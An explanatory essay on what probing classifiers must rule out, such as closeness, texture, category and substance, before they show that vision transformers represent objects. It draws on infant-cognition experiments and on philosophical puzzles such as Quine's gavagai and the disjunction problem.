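# What a probe must rule out before it shows that a model represents objects

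## What a probe measures and what counts as an object

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. When the network processes a photograph of a desk, for example, a probe might predict whether the picture contains a mug, or whether two spots lie on the same mug. The probe's only input is the numbers the network computes while producing its output. The method dates from the mid-2010s, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count it among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks encode.

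A probe may predict "same object" accurately because the network represents objects, or because two spots on one object also tend to lie close together, share a colour and belong to one category. A probe that picked up any one of these cues would also score well.

### Building a probe

A neural network computes in stages, or layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, which are its activations for that input. Much recent work on objects concerns vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images by cutting each image into a grid of small squares, or patches, and treating the patches like words in a sentence. A 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch enters the network as a list of numbers that encodes its pixels and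 its position in the grid. At every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other patches, so halfway through the network the activations at a patch on a mug's handle also depend on other parts of the image. DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without human labels, has 24 layers.

To build a probe, researchers first freeze the network's weights so that they no longer change. They then run images through the network and save the activations at the layer they want to study. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, because probes take readings at many places in a model without influencing it.

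A probe also needs correct labels. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) took them from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with an outline around each object, and assigned each patch to an object by majority vote among its pixels. Two patches assigned to the same object make a "same object" pair.

The simplest probe is linear. Barez and colleagues write it as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h stands for the activations, ŷ is the prediction, and g is a fixed function that turns the result into, say, a probability. Training adjusts only W and b. A probe that merely adds evidence from patch x to evidence from patch y can't express that the two match, because each patch contributes the same amount whatever the other looks like. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, therefore also tried a probe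 that multiplies the features of one patch with those of the other, in essence xᵀWy + b. This probe, called a same-object probe here, predicts whether two patches belong to the same object, a property they call IsSameObject.

Last, the researchers test the probe on images it was not trained on, because a probe with many adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on the baseline, which is the score one can reach without information about the property. In the data of Li and colleagues, most pairs come from different objects, so a rule that always answers "different" is right in 72.6% of cases, and a probe that scored 75% would be little better than that rule.

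### Decodable is less than represented

A property is decodable from a layer if a probe can predict it from that layer's activations. People usually mean more than this by "represented". *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) uses a deliberately modest definition, on which a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. Probe accuracy is evidence about whether the activations carry the information, but not about whether they play a role because of it.

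Activations can easily carry information about a property. A network computes its activations H from the image X alone, so H cannot hold more information about any property Z of the image than X does: I(Z; H) ≤ I(Z; X). Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw file contents. The printout holds more information, but a person would recognize the lion in time to run only from the photograph. Similarly, according to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), a language model's word vectors contain, under a mild assumption, exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does.

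A layer is therefore interesting for how easily a simple classifier can extract information from it, not merely for containing that information. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to predict image category at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured, although no layer had added any information. A failed probe therefore proves little. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a structure a linear probe misses may still be there in a form that only a more complex probe can recover.

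Some researchers call anything that carries information a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of strictness: states that carry information, states that carry relevant information in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. At the loosest level, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is acceptable and common in machine learning, but it is poorly suited to claims about objects. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright strip beside a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two things, and a patch of texture. At the loosest level it represents all three, but anyone who says that a network represents objects presumably means to exclude the texture.

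Accuracy alone cannot rule out other explanations, because a probe can use any information that separates the labels. Ritchie and colleagues give an example from brain imaging, where classifiers can decode the orientation of lines from scans of the primary visual cortex. Neuroscientists know that this region encodes orientation in columns of cells, which are about 2 millimetres across in humans. But a typical scan measures blocks of tissue more than 2 millimetres on each side, too coarse to pick out the columns directly. The classifier might instead use uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the region maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even though the region represents orientation and the classifier can decode it, we can't infer that the classifier uses the same signal as the brain.

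Experimenters can create this situation on purpose in artificial networks. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained a text classifier that did not use a certain concept, then trained a probe to predict that concept from the classifier's activations. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's task, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy rose as the correlation was strengthened, even though the classifier still did not use the concept, because the probe was reading the task feature correlated with it. An *alternative* is a property that a probe can read instead of the claimed one in this way.

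Even a probe that reads exactly the right property doesn't show what role that property plays in the model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts shapes. In its final layers, a probe could read the count from patches on the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count no longer changed the model's answer. Stricter definitions of representation therefore add conditions. For example, *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, which require that the system use the information and be able to misrepresent.

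### Four claims with one name

"The network represents objects" can mean at least four things, and each requires different labels. Two identical white mugs on a wooden desk can serve as an example.

Representing objects can mean separating figure from ground. In an image of two mugs in front of a wall, the network would mark patches on the mugs as part of some object and patches on the wall as background. A probe for this classifies one patch at a time. It should give the same answer for both mugs, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the network tells them apart.

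Grouping is the claim that the network represents which patches belong together, for example that the left mug's handle goes with the left mug's rim and not with the other handle. A same-object probe is supposed to test this claim. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) describes SpelkeNet, a model built to find objects by predicting motion. Its design shows how grouping differs from separating figure from ground. One map shows which regions would be likely to move if pushed, such as a chair or a car but not the sky, and this roughly divides the scene into figure and ground. Finding where one object ends and the next begins requires a second map, which predicts what else in the scene would move when a given spot does.

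Recognising a category is different from separating individual objects, since a network could label two mugs flawlessly without telling them apart. An object can also be grouped without being named. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) mentions complex novel objects that have no named category but visibly move as units. Claims that a model represents a category also have alternatives to rule out. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* discusses whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things.

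The last ability is following one individual object through time. If someone slides the left mug behind a laptop and a mug comes out on the other side, only the history of movement helps determine whether it is the same one, because the mugs look alike and belong to the same category. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) cites psychology experiments on tracking several items while they pass out of sight, and others on object permanence, the ability to keep track of a hidden object, in infants of five months and younger. A probe on still photographs cannot test this ability, so high accuracy on pairs of patches from photographs is at most evidence for grouping.

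### What an object is not

The labels also depend on how an object is defined. A popular definition comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (2022) describes a Spelke object as a collection of physical stuff that moves together under everyday physical actions. A mug is one example, because lifting the handle lifts the rest of the mug.

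The grain of the wooden desk does not count as an object. It is a texture, a pattern that repeats over a surface and has no outline apart from the desk's. The coffee in the mug is a substance, so half of it is still coffee, whereas half a mug is not a mug. The handle is a harder case because it has a definite shape and boundary, like the mug, but it is a part and normally moves only with the whole. Venkatesh and colleagues leave camera lenses out of their test images for this reason, along with shadows and the logos on bottles.

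Spilling coffee is an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) sets out the usual contrast between objects, which exist, and events, which happen. Objects have fairly crisp boundaries in space and vague ones in time, while events have fairly crisp boundaries in time and vague ones in space. We can easily say when the spill began, but not exactly where it was. Not all philosophers accept a difference in kind. Quine thought of objects as extended in time just as they are in space, which makes a mug something like a very slow event. The ordinary contrast is enough for testing a network, because a network can register that something is happening in a patch of video without registering which object it is happening to.

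Definitions of an object differ on borderline cases. The dataset from which Venkatesh and colleagues drew most of their images labels kitchen sinks and traffic signs as things. They removed these because a sink does not move when someone pushes it. Probes trained on the original and trimmed labels could therefore use the same activations but test different definitions of an object.

### How closeness can pass for objecthood

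Suppose we test a same-object probe on 1,000 pairs of patches, and in half of the pairs both patches come from the same object. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic because, as Singal notes, two patches drawn at random from one object are usually close together.

| | Close together | Far apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Different objects | 75 | 425 | 500 |

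A probe could score well on these pairs using only distance, by labeling two patches "same" whenever they are close. This is possible because each patch's position enters the network along with its pixels. The probe would be right on the 450 close same-object pairs and the 425 distant pairs from different objects, or 87.5% of the 1,000 pairs, compared with 50% for always giving one answer. But it would be wrong on all 50 distant same-object pairs and all 75 close pairs from different objects.

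Testing a probe on held-out images can rule out memorisation, but it can't rule out an alternative explanation that applies to both the training and test images. Patches of one object lie close together in both sets, so a probe that relies only on proximity could still do well on the held-out images.

A second probe that responds to objects but errs on one pair in eight, whatever the distance, would also score 87.5%. The two probes' accuracy differs most on the 125 pairs for which closeness gives the wrong answer. The closeness probe gets none of these right, while the object probe gets about 109. If the experimenter had chosen 250 pairs for each of the four cells, the closeness probe would have scored 50% and the object probe would still have scored 87.5%.

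That would rule out only closeness as an explanation. A probe that outputs "same" whenever two patches share a category would get all 50 distant same-object pairs right, because both ends of a mug have the category "mug". It would be wrong about the two mugs side by side, but this error would show up only if the test included such pairs.

### A claim that a test can refute

Baker and colleagues give a template for hypotheses about usable information, which states that a certain piece of information is represented in a certain layer in a certain format. For objects, the template also needs a contrast because, as the example shows, "object information" in a layer may be information about distance. Researchers also have to state how strong their claim is. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a range from extracting a correlated signal to steering the model by editing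 that signal. A probe on its own supports only a claim at the weak end of this range.

A claim that a probe can test therefore names the layer, the inputs, and the alternatives from which the layer distinguishes objects. An example could be that, in photographs of furnished rooms, a quadratic probe on layer 18 of DINOv2-Large distinguishes two patches on one object from two patches on different objects that are close together, similar in texture, or of the same category. This claim is false as stated if accuracy drops to the baseline on neighbouring patches from different objects or on patches from two identical mugs.

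## Listing the alternatives, with infant research as a precedent

Infants cannot report what they see, so developmental psychologists infer it from behaviour, much as researchers infer what a network encodes from a probe's accuracy. Most of these psychologists now think that infants represent objects, at least in a modest sense. They came to this view over several decades by asking what else could explain each result, then designing an experiment in which that alternative predicted a different outcome. Many of the alternatives they tested apply to neural networks too.

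### What looking time measures

The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that young babies do not represent hidden objects as still existing, because babies under eight or nine months do not lift a cover to get the toy beneath it. In *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, Carey (1994) suggests that these babies may instead know the toy is there but be unable to carry out one action for the sake of another. Looking requires no such planning, and even newborns control what they look at.

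Researchers use how long babies look at something in two main ways. In habituation, a baby sees a series of displays that share a feature, such as two cups, two shoes and two hats, until it looks only half as long as it did at first. The experimenter then changes that feature, for instance by showing three things. If the baby looks longer again, it has noticed the change. In the violation-of-expectation method, the baby watches a partly hidden event and then sees either a possible or an impossible outcome. The psychologist Karen Wynn put an object on a small stage, raised a screen in front of it and brought a second object behind the screen by hand. When she lowered the screen, babies looked longer at one object than at two. They also looked longer at three than at two, so they expected exactly two, not just more than one.

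A longer look shows only that the baby distinguishes the two outcomes. The baby may be surprised, or it may find one display newer, more familiar or more attractive. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, measured attractiveness separately. Ten-month-olds who saw the final displays with no event beforehand looked at a pair of different toys for 11.7 seconds on average and at a single toy for 8.3. If babies look equally long at one toy and two after an event, they have therefore moved away from their baseline preference for two, and this can count as success. A baseline serves the same purpose in a probe study.

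The people who time the looks could also bias the measurements if they knew what was on the stage, so Xu and Carey kept it out of their sight. As a check, Xu and Carey asked observers to guess from videos of 49 babies which order of outcomes each baby had seen. The observers got 26 right, which is about chance.

A well-measured effect may still not be about objects. Feigenson and Carey (2003) report that babies habituated to two of something look longer at three, whether the things are dots, objects, syllables or jumps. A jump is an event, so a baby's sensitivity to "two" doesn't show that it represents two objects.

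Other measures can support looking times or cast doubt on them. Xu and Carey describe an experiment in which 12-month-olds saw toys come out of a box one at a time and go back in. The babies reached into the box about twice if they had seen two different toys, and about once if they had seen one toy twice. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) found that infants' pupils widened when a hidden toy failed to reappear, and widened less when the toy had left before the hiding. This held only at 18 months, although looking-time studies had found evidence that much younger babies track hidden objects.

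### Piles that look like objects

In Wynn's experiment, the baby sees a single object on the stage just before the screen goes up, and the impossible outcome shows the same scene again. The psychologists Cohen and Marks suggested that babies look longer at this outcome because it is familiar. If so, they need not represent anything behind the screen.

*Infants' tracking of objects and collections* (Chiang and Wynn, 2000) gives evidence against this explanation. Eight-month-olds watched pyramids made of blocks. In one condition, each pyramid stayed in one piece. In the other, the babies saw it come apart into five pieces and go back together. A screen then covered one pyramid, a second pyramid went behind another screen, and the babies were shown either one pyramid or two. A preference for familiar pictures should have had the same effect in both conditions, because the pictures were the same.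 Yet the babies kept track only of the pyramids that had stayed whole. But a pyramid that comes apart also changes shape, and the change of shape alone might make it hard to follow.

Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002), in *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count*, separated these two explanations. The first of their three items was a rigid cone, 15 centimetres across, coated with sand so that at rest it looked exactly like a sand pile. The second was a lump of soft toy putty in sand-coloured cloth, which held together but changed shape. The third was real sand, poured from a clear cup. Each of 46 eight-month-olds handled one of the three for 30 seconds and then saw the familiar sequence: one item on the stage, a screen in front of it, a second lowered or poured behind the screen, and an outcome of one or two items. A second experiment, with 47 other babies, used two separate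 screens 16 centimetres apart. The table gives the number of babies whose preference for the single item was stronger in the test than at baseline.

| | One wide screen | Two separate screens |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid cone | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Soft lump | 8 of 14 | 12 of 16 |
| Sand | 6 of 16 | 6 of 15 |

With the wide screen, babies looked at one cone for 4.8 seconds and at two for 3.6, the reverse of their baseline preference. They failed with sand, looking for 3.3 and 3.9 seconds, and also with the soft lump, perhaps because two lumps behind one screen could have merged. With separate screens, which ruled out merging, they succeeded with the lump but still failed with sand. A changing shape is therefore not enough to explain the failure with sand. The most likely obstacle is that sand does not hold together. The groups were small, and the effect for the rigid cone in the second experiment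 was not quite significant (p = 0.06), but the contrast between cone and sand was significant in both experiments.

The familiarity explanation predicts equal success with all three items, since the single item on the stage always matched the impossible outcome. Infants did not succeed equally, but this counts against the explanation only for eight-month-olds. Cohen and Marks had tested four-month-olds, and Huntley-Fenner and colleagues accept that the explanation may hold at that age.

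Babies could also respond to the total visible amount, since two cones have about twice the surface of one. *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (2000) acknowledges that sensitivity to continuous quantities like this probably contributed to the results of many experiments on number. But this sensitivity cannot explain why babies succeed with cones and fail with sand when the amounts are the same. Hespos and colleagues (2011) list studies in which babies discriminated surface area and length of outline, so babies are not insensitive to amounts in general.

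Babies know something about sand. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues cite an experiment in which babies looked longer when sand poured into a closed container came out at the other end. But at eight months they seem to lack a way to treat a portion of sand as one thing that they can follow. Rips and Hespos (2015), in *Divisions of the Physical World*, suggest that babies have trouble relating substances to objects, not that they are ignorant of substances.

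### Following a path and noticing a feature

A baby that follows objects should be able to tell two identical ones apart. Xu and Carey tested 24 ten-month-olds with pairs of identical toys, such as two yellow ducks, and two screens with a gap between them. One duck came out from behind the left screen and went back, then the other did the same at the right screen, and nothing crossed the gap. When the screens were removed, the babies looked at one toy for 9.3 seconds and at two for 7.5, although at baseline they had looked slightly longer at two. Because the toys in each pair had the same appearance and category, the babies must have used the break in the path to infer that there was a second one.

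When a single duck did cross the gap, babies looked longer at two ducks than at one. They may have expected one duck, but Xu and Carey point out that two ducks may just have been new to babies who had seen only one at a time.

In the next experiment, a duck came out on one side of a single wide screen and a ball on the other, never together. An adult would infer two objects from the difference between the toys. Ten-month-olds looked at one toy for 7.3 seconds and at two for 10.3, a preference no different from the baseline. But babies who had first seen both toys at once for about three seconds looked about equally long at both outcomes (6.7 and 6.8 seconds). Only 5 of these 16 babies preferred the pair, compared with 15 of the 16 who had not seen the toys together.

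The first group might have failed to notice that a duck is not a ball. To check, Xu and Carey left the toys in view between their trips behind the screen and timed how long the babies looked. Babies who saw only the duck soon lost interest, but those who saw the duck and ball alternate stayed interested longer. So they noticed the difference without concluding that there were two things. Using familiar items, such as a bottle and a ball, did not help ten-month-olds. Babies did succeed at 12 months, though the experiment could not establish whether they relied on the category "bottle" or just on a bottle's shape.

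The two findings rule out different alternatives. Babies who infer that there are two identical ducks cannot be telling them apart by their features. The babies who saw a duck and a ball show that registering a change in features is not the same as representing two objects.

The age of 12 months is less certain. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in infancy*, found that babies could use features from about seven and a half months in simpler tasks. One explanation is that babies find it easier to judge a single hiding event than to compare it with a later scene in which nothing is hidden. Success shows that babies have an ability under the tested conditions, but they may fail because of the task even if they have the ability. Similarly, a probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks object representations.

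Babies also rely on motion to find the boundaries between objects. *Bases for object individuation in infancy* (Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor, 2000) reports that five-month-olds reach for two touching surfaces as if they were one large object, but as if they were two after seeing them move separately. Differences in colour and texture do not seem to be enough. Carey describes babies who, after habituating to pairs of objects, looked longer at two touching blocks that differed in size, texture and colour, as if the blocks were one object. An adult would count two, so an infant's "object" does not quite match an adult's.

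### Giving names to objects and substances

The sand experiment depends on the difference between an object and what it is made of. Both are in the same place at the same time, but they have different histories. Porcelain exists before someone makes it into a cup, and it survives when the cup breaks. Objects can also outlast their material. Rips and Hespos describe a study in which adults imagined a machine that rebuilt a lion named Fred from copies of its particles and destroyed the originals. On over 90% of trials, the adults judged that the result was still Fred. An object also needs some relation that holds its parts together, whereas a quantity of water is still one quantity when it is scattered.

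Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, asked whether two-year-olds distinguish objects from substances when they learn a word. This was partly a test of the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that children acquire the distinction through grammar. The experimenter showed a child an unfamiliar object, such as a T-shaped metal plumbing joint, and called it "my blicket". The child then had to pick the blicket from a plastic T and a few pieces of the metal. For a substance, the experimenter might name some hair gel arranged in a shape, and the child chose between another substance in the same shape and the same gel in a different shape.

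Two-year-olds chose the match in shape and number on 89% of object trials but only 32% of substance trials. At two and a half, the figures were 91% and 16%. Each age group had 24 children. If children extended words only by the most noticeable feature, they should have used shape for both objects and substances, or material for both. The pattern held even though the objects had plain shapes, such as pyramids and half eggs, and the substances lay in elaborate ones. An earlier experiment had paired elaborate objects with plain blobs and found the same pattern. The two-year-olds' command of the relevant grammar did not predict their choices.

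A subtler explanation in terms of features is that children may attend to shape when a thing is solid and to texture when it is not, without thinking of a blicket as one individual thing. Soja and colleagues reply that number matters too. When the wrong choice was a single whole object of the original material, instead of three pieces, children of two and a half chose by shape only 73% of the time. They think children had found the original task easy because three pieces cannot be a blicket.

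Children's preference for whole objects weakens this reply. In a control experiment, the experimenter showed 12 two-year-olds the same choices without naming anything and asked which they would like to play with. They picked the whole object 65% of the time. That is well below 89%, so the preference cannot explain the main result. But it could explain some of the drop to 73%, since a whole object is a more tempting wrong answer than a few bits of metal.

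### Tracking without a concept of an object

Babies might pass all the looking tests with a fairly simple part of vision. Adults can follow a few moving items at once, and many psychologists explain this by temporary records, called object files, that stay attached to an item as it moves. Each file can record features such as "red" or "round", but location and path determine which item it belongs to. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues give three reasons to think that babies use the same system: babies can also follow only a few items, they give priority to paths over features, and they do worse the more often they have to update their memory of a hidden scene.

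It is well established that, over short exposures, people rely on an object's path more than its features to judge whether it is the same object. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* (2014) reports this for both infants and adults. Xu and Carey mention flickering displays in which adults see a red square turn into a green circle if this requires less movement than seeing each shape stay the same. But features must matter over longer periods, or a baby could never recognise a toy that someone had moved while the baby slept.

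Some researchers take object files to show that babies have no real concept of an object. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues accept that babies use object files but reject this conclusion, because whatever system the babies use can track a solid cone but not a pile of sand that looks just like it. *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory* (2024) also supports a link between tracking and physical expectations. Participants watched objects pass behind a screen, where an object sometimes appeared or vanished impossibly. These events disrupted a brain signal that accompanies tracking, which should not happen if tracking depends only on simple visual properties.

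None of this settles whether babies have a richer concept of an object. The modest sense is often enough for a claim about a neural network. A network that kept cohesive things apart and followed them would represent objects in the senses of grouping and tracking, even if it could not reason about them.

### A list for neural networks

The infant experiments suggest listing what a baby or a probe could be using instead of a representation of objects, then finding a case where the two would lead to different results. The table does this for the claim that a model groups patches into objects or follows an object through time. Some rows have no close counterpart in infant research, so their last column gives the nearest precaution.

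| Alternative | What could produce the score | What would separate it from an object | Infant precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe itself | Associations the probe learns in its own training | Train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does equally well, its score says little about the model | Observers who could not guess the outcomes |
| Image layout | Usual positions of things in pictures | Move the object somewhere unusual. The answer should stay the same | Xu and Carey varied the side on which a single toy appeared |
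| Texture | A shared surface pattern | Two objects with one texture should count as two, and one object with two textures as one | Sand-coated cone and real sand |
| Closeness | Distance between patches | Neighbouring patches on two touching objects should count as different, and distant patches on one object as the same | Touching surfaces, which babies separate once they move apart |
| Category | The kind of thing each patch shows | Two identical mugs should count as two | Identical ducks behind two screens |
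| Part | Membership of one handle or lid | A mug's handle and body should count as one object | Only indirect: surfaces that move separately count as two |
| Substance | A shared material | Push two piles of sand together and they become one pile, while two solid cones remain two | Huntley-Fenner and colleagues |
| Motion | Similar speed and direction | Two objects moving in step should count as two, and an object that stops should still count as one | Only partial: babies use paths as evidence of objects |
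| Event | Something happening at a place | The object should persist before and after the event, and a different object in the same event should change the answer | Babies notice a change in the number of jumps too |

The rows on closeness and motion describe alternatives to objects, but both cues are also good evidence of objects, for babies and presumably for networks. A model can use motion to work out where a mug ends and still pass the test. It fails if it represents only the motion, and so treats two mugs on the same moving tray as one object.

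Researchers have already adapted some infant tests for models. For example, *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022) borrowed a test in which a falling plank should come to rest on a hidden object. But there seems to be hardly any equivalent of the sand experiment for models, and none of the same-object probe studies described so far compared an object with a substance made to look like it. This gap matters because photographs often show sea, grass and sand. If a dataset includes outlines of the sea as well as the boats, two patches of sea count as a "same object" pair, and a probe that detects only whether the material is the same will classify the pair correctly.

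A test for models could copy the cone and the pile almost exactly, but it would need video, because the two look the same at rest and no probe could separate them from a single photograph. They look different only when someone lifts the cone by its string or pours the sand. A probe could then read the activations for the final frames, in which both versions again show what look like the same two piles. If the model carries the information forward, the probe should be able to tell two solid things from two portions of sand. The model doesn't have to lose track of the sand as eight-month-olds do, since adults can follow a pile and still know that it isn't an object like the cone.

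## Deciding which alternatives can be set aside

The table has nine rows, and a critic could always add another. For example, the probe might be detecting "same object or same shadow", or "same object, except in night-time pictures". Nobody can test every such alternative, so anyone who claims that a model represents objects needs a reason to set some aside untested. Philosophers have looked for such a reason since at least 1960, mostly in arguments about words, frogs and infants.

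### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist learning a language that nobody has translated. Its speakers agree to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view, and the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit. So is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's life. If "gavagai" applied to parts or stages instead of whole rabbits, the speakers would agree to it in exactly the same situations.

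Pointing can't settle what "gavagai" refers to, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a part and a stage of it. The linguist would have to ask something like "Is this the same gavagai as that?", pointing first to the ear and then to a foot. "Yes" seems to favour rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist also has to translate the native word for "same". If that word means "belongs with", a speaker who talks only about parts will say yes too. Quine argues that the linguist can keep any of the rival translations by adjusting the translation of "same" to fit it. Later philosophers have tried to find sentences that would decide between them. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2007) mentions several such attempts, along with patches that others have suggested in reply.

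Using a same-object probe on a network is very like asking the linguist's question. Given a patch on a rabbit's ear and a patch on its foot, the probe predicts "same". But "same" is the experimenter's label. The activations may carry some relation between any two patches on one rabbit, which we can describe as "on the same object" or as "on parts that belong together". Both descriptions give every pair of patches the same label, so a probe trained for one is also a probe for the other.

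Quine's alternative differs from the one in the "part" row of the table. An ordinary photograph can reveal a network that separates a mug's handle from its body, but Quine's alternative covers every part at once and applies in exactly the same cases as "object".

### Flies, dust and the disjunction problem

When a frog snaps at a passing fly, some state of its visual system triggers the snap. A pellet of dust can trigger the same state. We would like to say that the state represents a fly and that the frog is mistaken about the dust, but Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, explains why this is hard to justify. Suppose that a state represents whatever it is correlated with. The frog's state correlates more strongly with "fly or pellet" than with "fly", because pellets trigger it too. So it represents "fly or pellet", and the frog was right about the dust.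 The same reasoning applies to anything else that triggers the state, so the frog can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is an "or" statement.

Suppose a same-object probe is right on 912 of 960 ordinary pairs of patches. Another 40 pairs come from identical mugs standing side by side, and the probe answers "same" on 36 of them. Its answers then fit the description "same object" on 916 of the 1,000 pairs, and "same object or identical neighbour" on 948. A critic could fit all 1,000 by adding the remaining 52 errors to the second description one by one as exceptions.

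A better fit is therefore not enough to show that the model represents the disjunction, since some disjunction always fits perfectly. But the two disjunctions differ in what they predict. If the probe responds to identical neighbours, it should also fail on two identical chairs, which the experimenter can check with new pictures. A list of 52 individual failures predicts nothing about the next one. It is reasonable to require anyone who proposes an alternative to say where else the probe should make errors.

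Some disjunctions will meet the requirement, and we should accept those. Altschul allows that a creature that can't tell two things apart may represent "one or the other". Similarly, a network that responds identically to a mug and to a life-size photograph of a mug may represent something broader than mugs, in which case its response to the photograph isn't a mistake.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who gave the disjunction problem its modern form, also tried to solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates the first version of his solution to 1987. On this account, the frog's state represents flies because pellets trigger it only because flies do. If flies stopped triggering it, pellets would stop too, but the frog could learn to ignore pellets and still respond to flies. One could try this with a network by retraining copies of it. But a fly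 triggers the state only because it is small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, the state might represent small, dark, moving things, and then responding to a pellet is not a mistake.

### Three kinds of alternative

Quine's nickel example is more useful to an experimenter than his rabbit example. An old American five-cent coin had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so every Indian nickel was a buffalo nickel. But a forger could make a coin with the head on one side and something else on the back. A novice who saw it would conclude that there were two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert would call it a fake. According to Quine, "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" differ in meaning for the novice even if no such coin ever turns up, because of how the novice would respond to one.

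Alternatives to "object" fall into three kinds, depending on which inputs could separate them from objects.

| Inputs that separate the alternative from "object" | Example | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ones | Closeness. Any crowded desk has neighbouring patches on different objects | Choose balanced pairs from existing pictures |
| Only unusual ones | Substance. A solid cone coated with sand looks like a pile of sand | Make the inputs specially |
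| None (coextensive) | Undetached parts in Quine's sense | Argument, since no test is possible |

Two properties are coextensive only if they agree on every possible input, not just on the pictures someone happens to have. In a set of photographs where nothing stands in front of anything else, "same object" always agrees with "same unbroken region", so the two can look coextensive. A picture of a dog behind a fence post separates them, because the post splits the visible parts of one dog into two regions. Similarly, separating a mug from a momentary stage of a mug requires video instead of a still photograph, because patches in the first and fiftieth frames may show the same mug but never the same stage. To defend the alternative, the critic has to change it to "stages in one continuous series", which is coextensive with "object".

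No experiment can rule out an alternative that is coextensive with "object", because the two apply in exactly the same cases. For the same reason, no user of the model will ever meet a case where the choice between them makes a difference. These alternatives matter for the theory of meaning, but someone who wants to know how a network will behave can set them aside and say "object".

Alternatives are harder to set aside when only unusual inputs can distinguish them from object representation, because a probe can fail on a strange picture for more than one reason. If a probe gives the wrong answer for the cone coated with sand, the network may be tracking substances, or it may handle unfamiliar pictures badly. To tell which, the experimenter needs a second picture that is equally strange but for which tracking objects and tracking substances would give the same answer. If the probe fails on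 that one too, the strangeness is probably the cause.

### What the animal needs

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks the science of perception already provides a way to rule out alternatives. Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light at the eye, so the light alone never determines what caused it. According to a review of Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that scientists can narrow the possible causes to those that matter for the animal's basic functions, such as eating, navigating, mating and escaping danger. In Altschul's description of the frog case, biologists explain the frog's survival by the whole bodies it catches, and they don't need to refer to undetached fly parts or slices of a fly's life. Burge concludes that the frog probably represents a moving body of a certain size and shape.

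Burge excludes the light itself for another reason. Perception involves constancies, which are abilities to represent a thing as the same although the stimulation changes. A sheet of white paper still looks white when a lamp shines on one corner. If our visual states represented the light, we would expect them to change whenever the light did. This argument applies well to networks, because an experimenter can change the lighting or the viewing angle and see whether the probe still groups the same patches. If it does, that rules out many alternatives that concern the image rather than the scene.

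Altschul thinks Burge has explained why the frog doesn't represent fly parts, but not how it can make mistakes, since it might represent "a moving body, or a row of still ones arranged to look like it". Appealing to the frog's needs doesn't rule this out. Fodor pointed out that where nearly all flies-or-pellets are flies, snapping at flies-or-pellets feeds a frog just as well as snapping at flies.

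Altschul's own defence of Burge uses a thought experiment. Human vision tends to treat a blurred edge on a pavement as the edge of a shadow, and a sharp one as a change of colour or material. This usually works because of how light behaves in our world. In an imaginary Sharp World, shadows usually have sharp edges, and changes of colour or material usually have blurred ones. Fred comes from our world, and Twin Fred, an exact duplicate, comes from Sharp World. Someone moves Twin Fred to our world without his noticing, and the two look at a puddle with a sharp edge. On Burge's view, what a perceptual state represents depends on the perceiver's "home environment", the one that shaped their visual system. So Fred correctly sees a change of material, while Twin Fred sees a shadow that isn't there. If their states represented disjunctions, such as "a shadow, or a change of material that looks like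 one", both would be right. Altschul concludes that such error-proof disjunctions are incompatible with Burge's theory.

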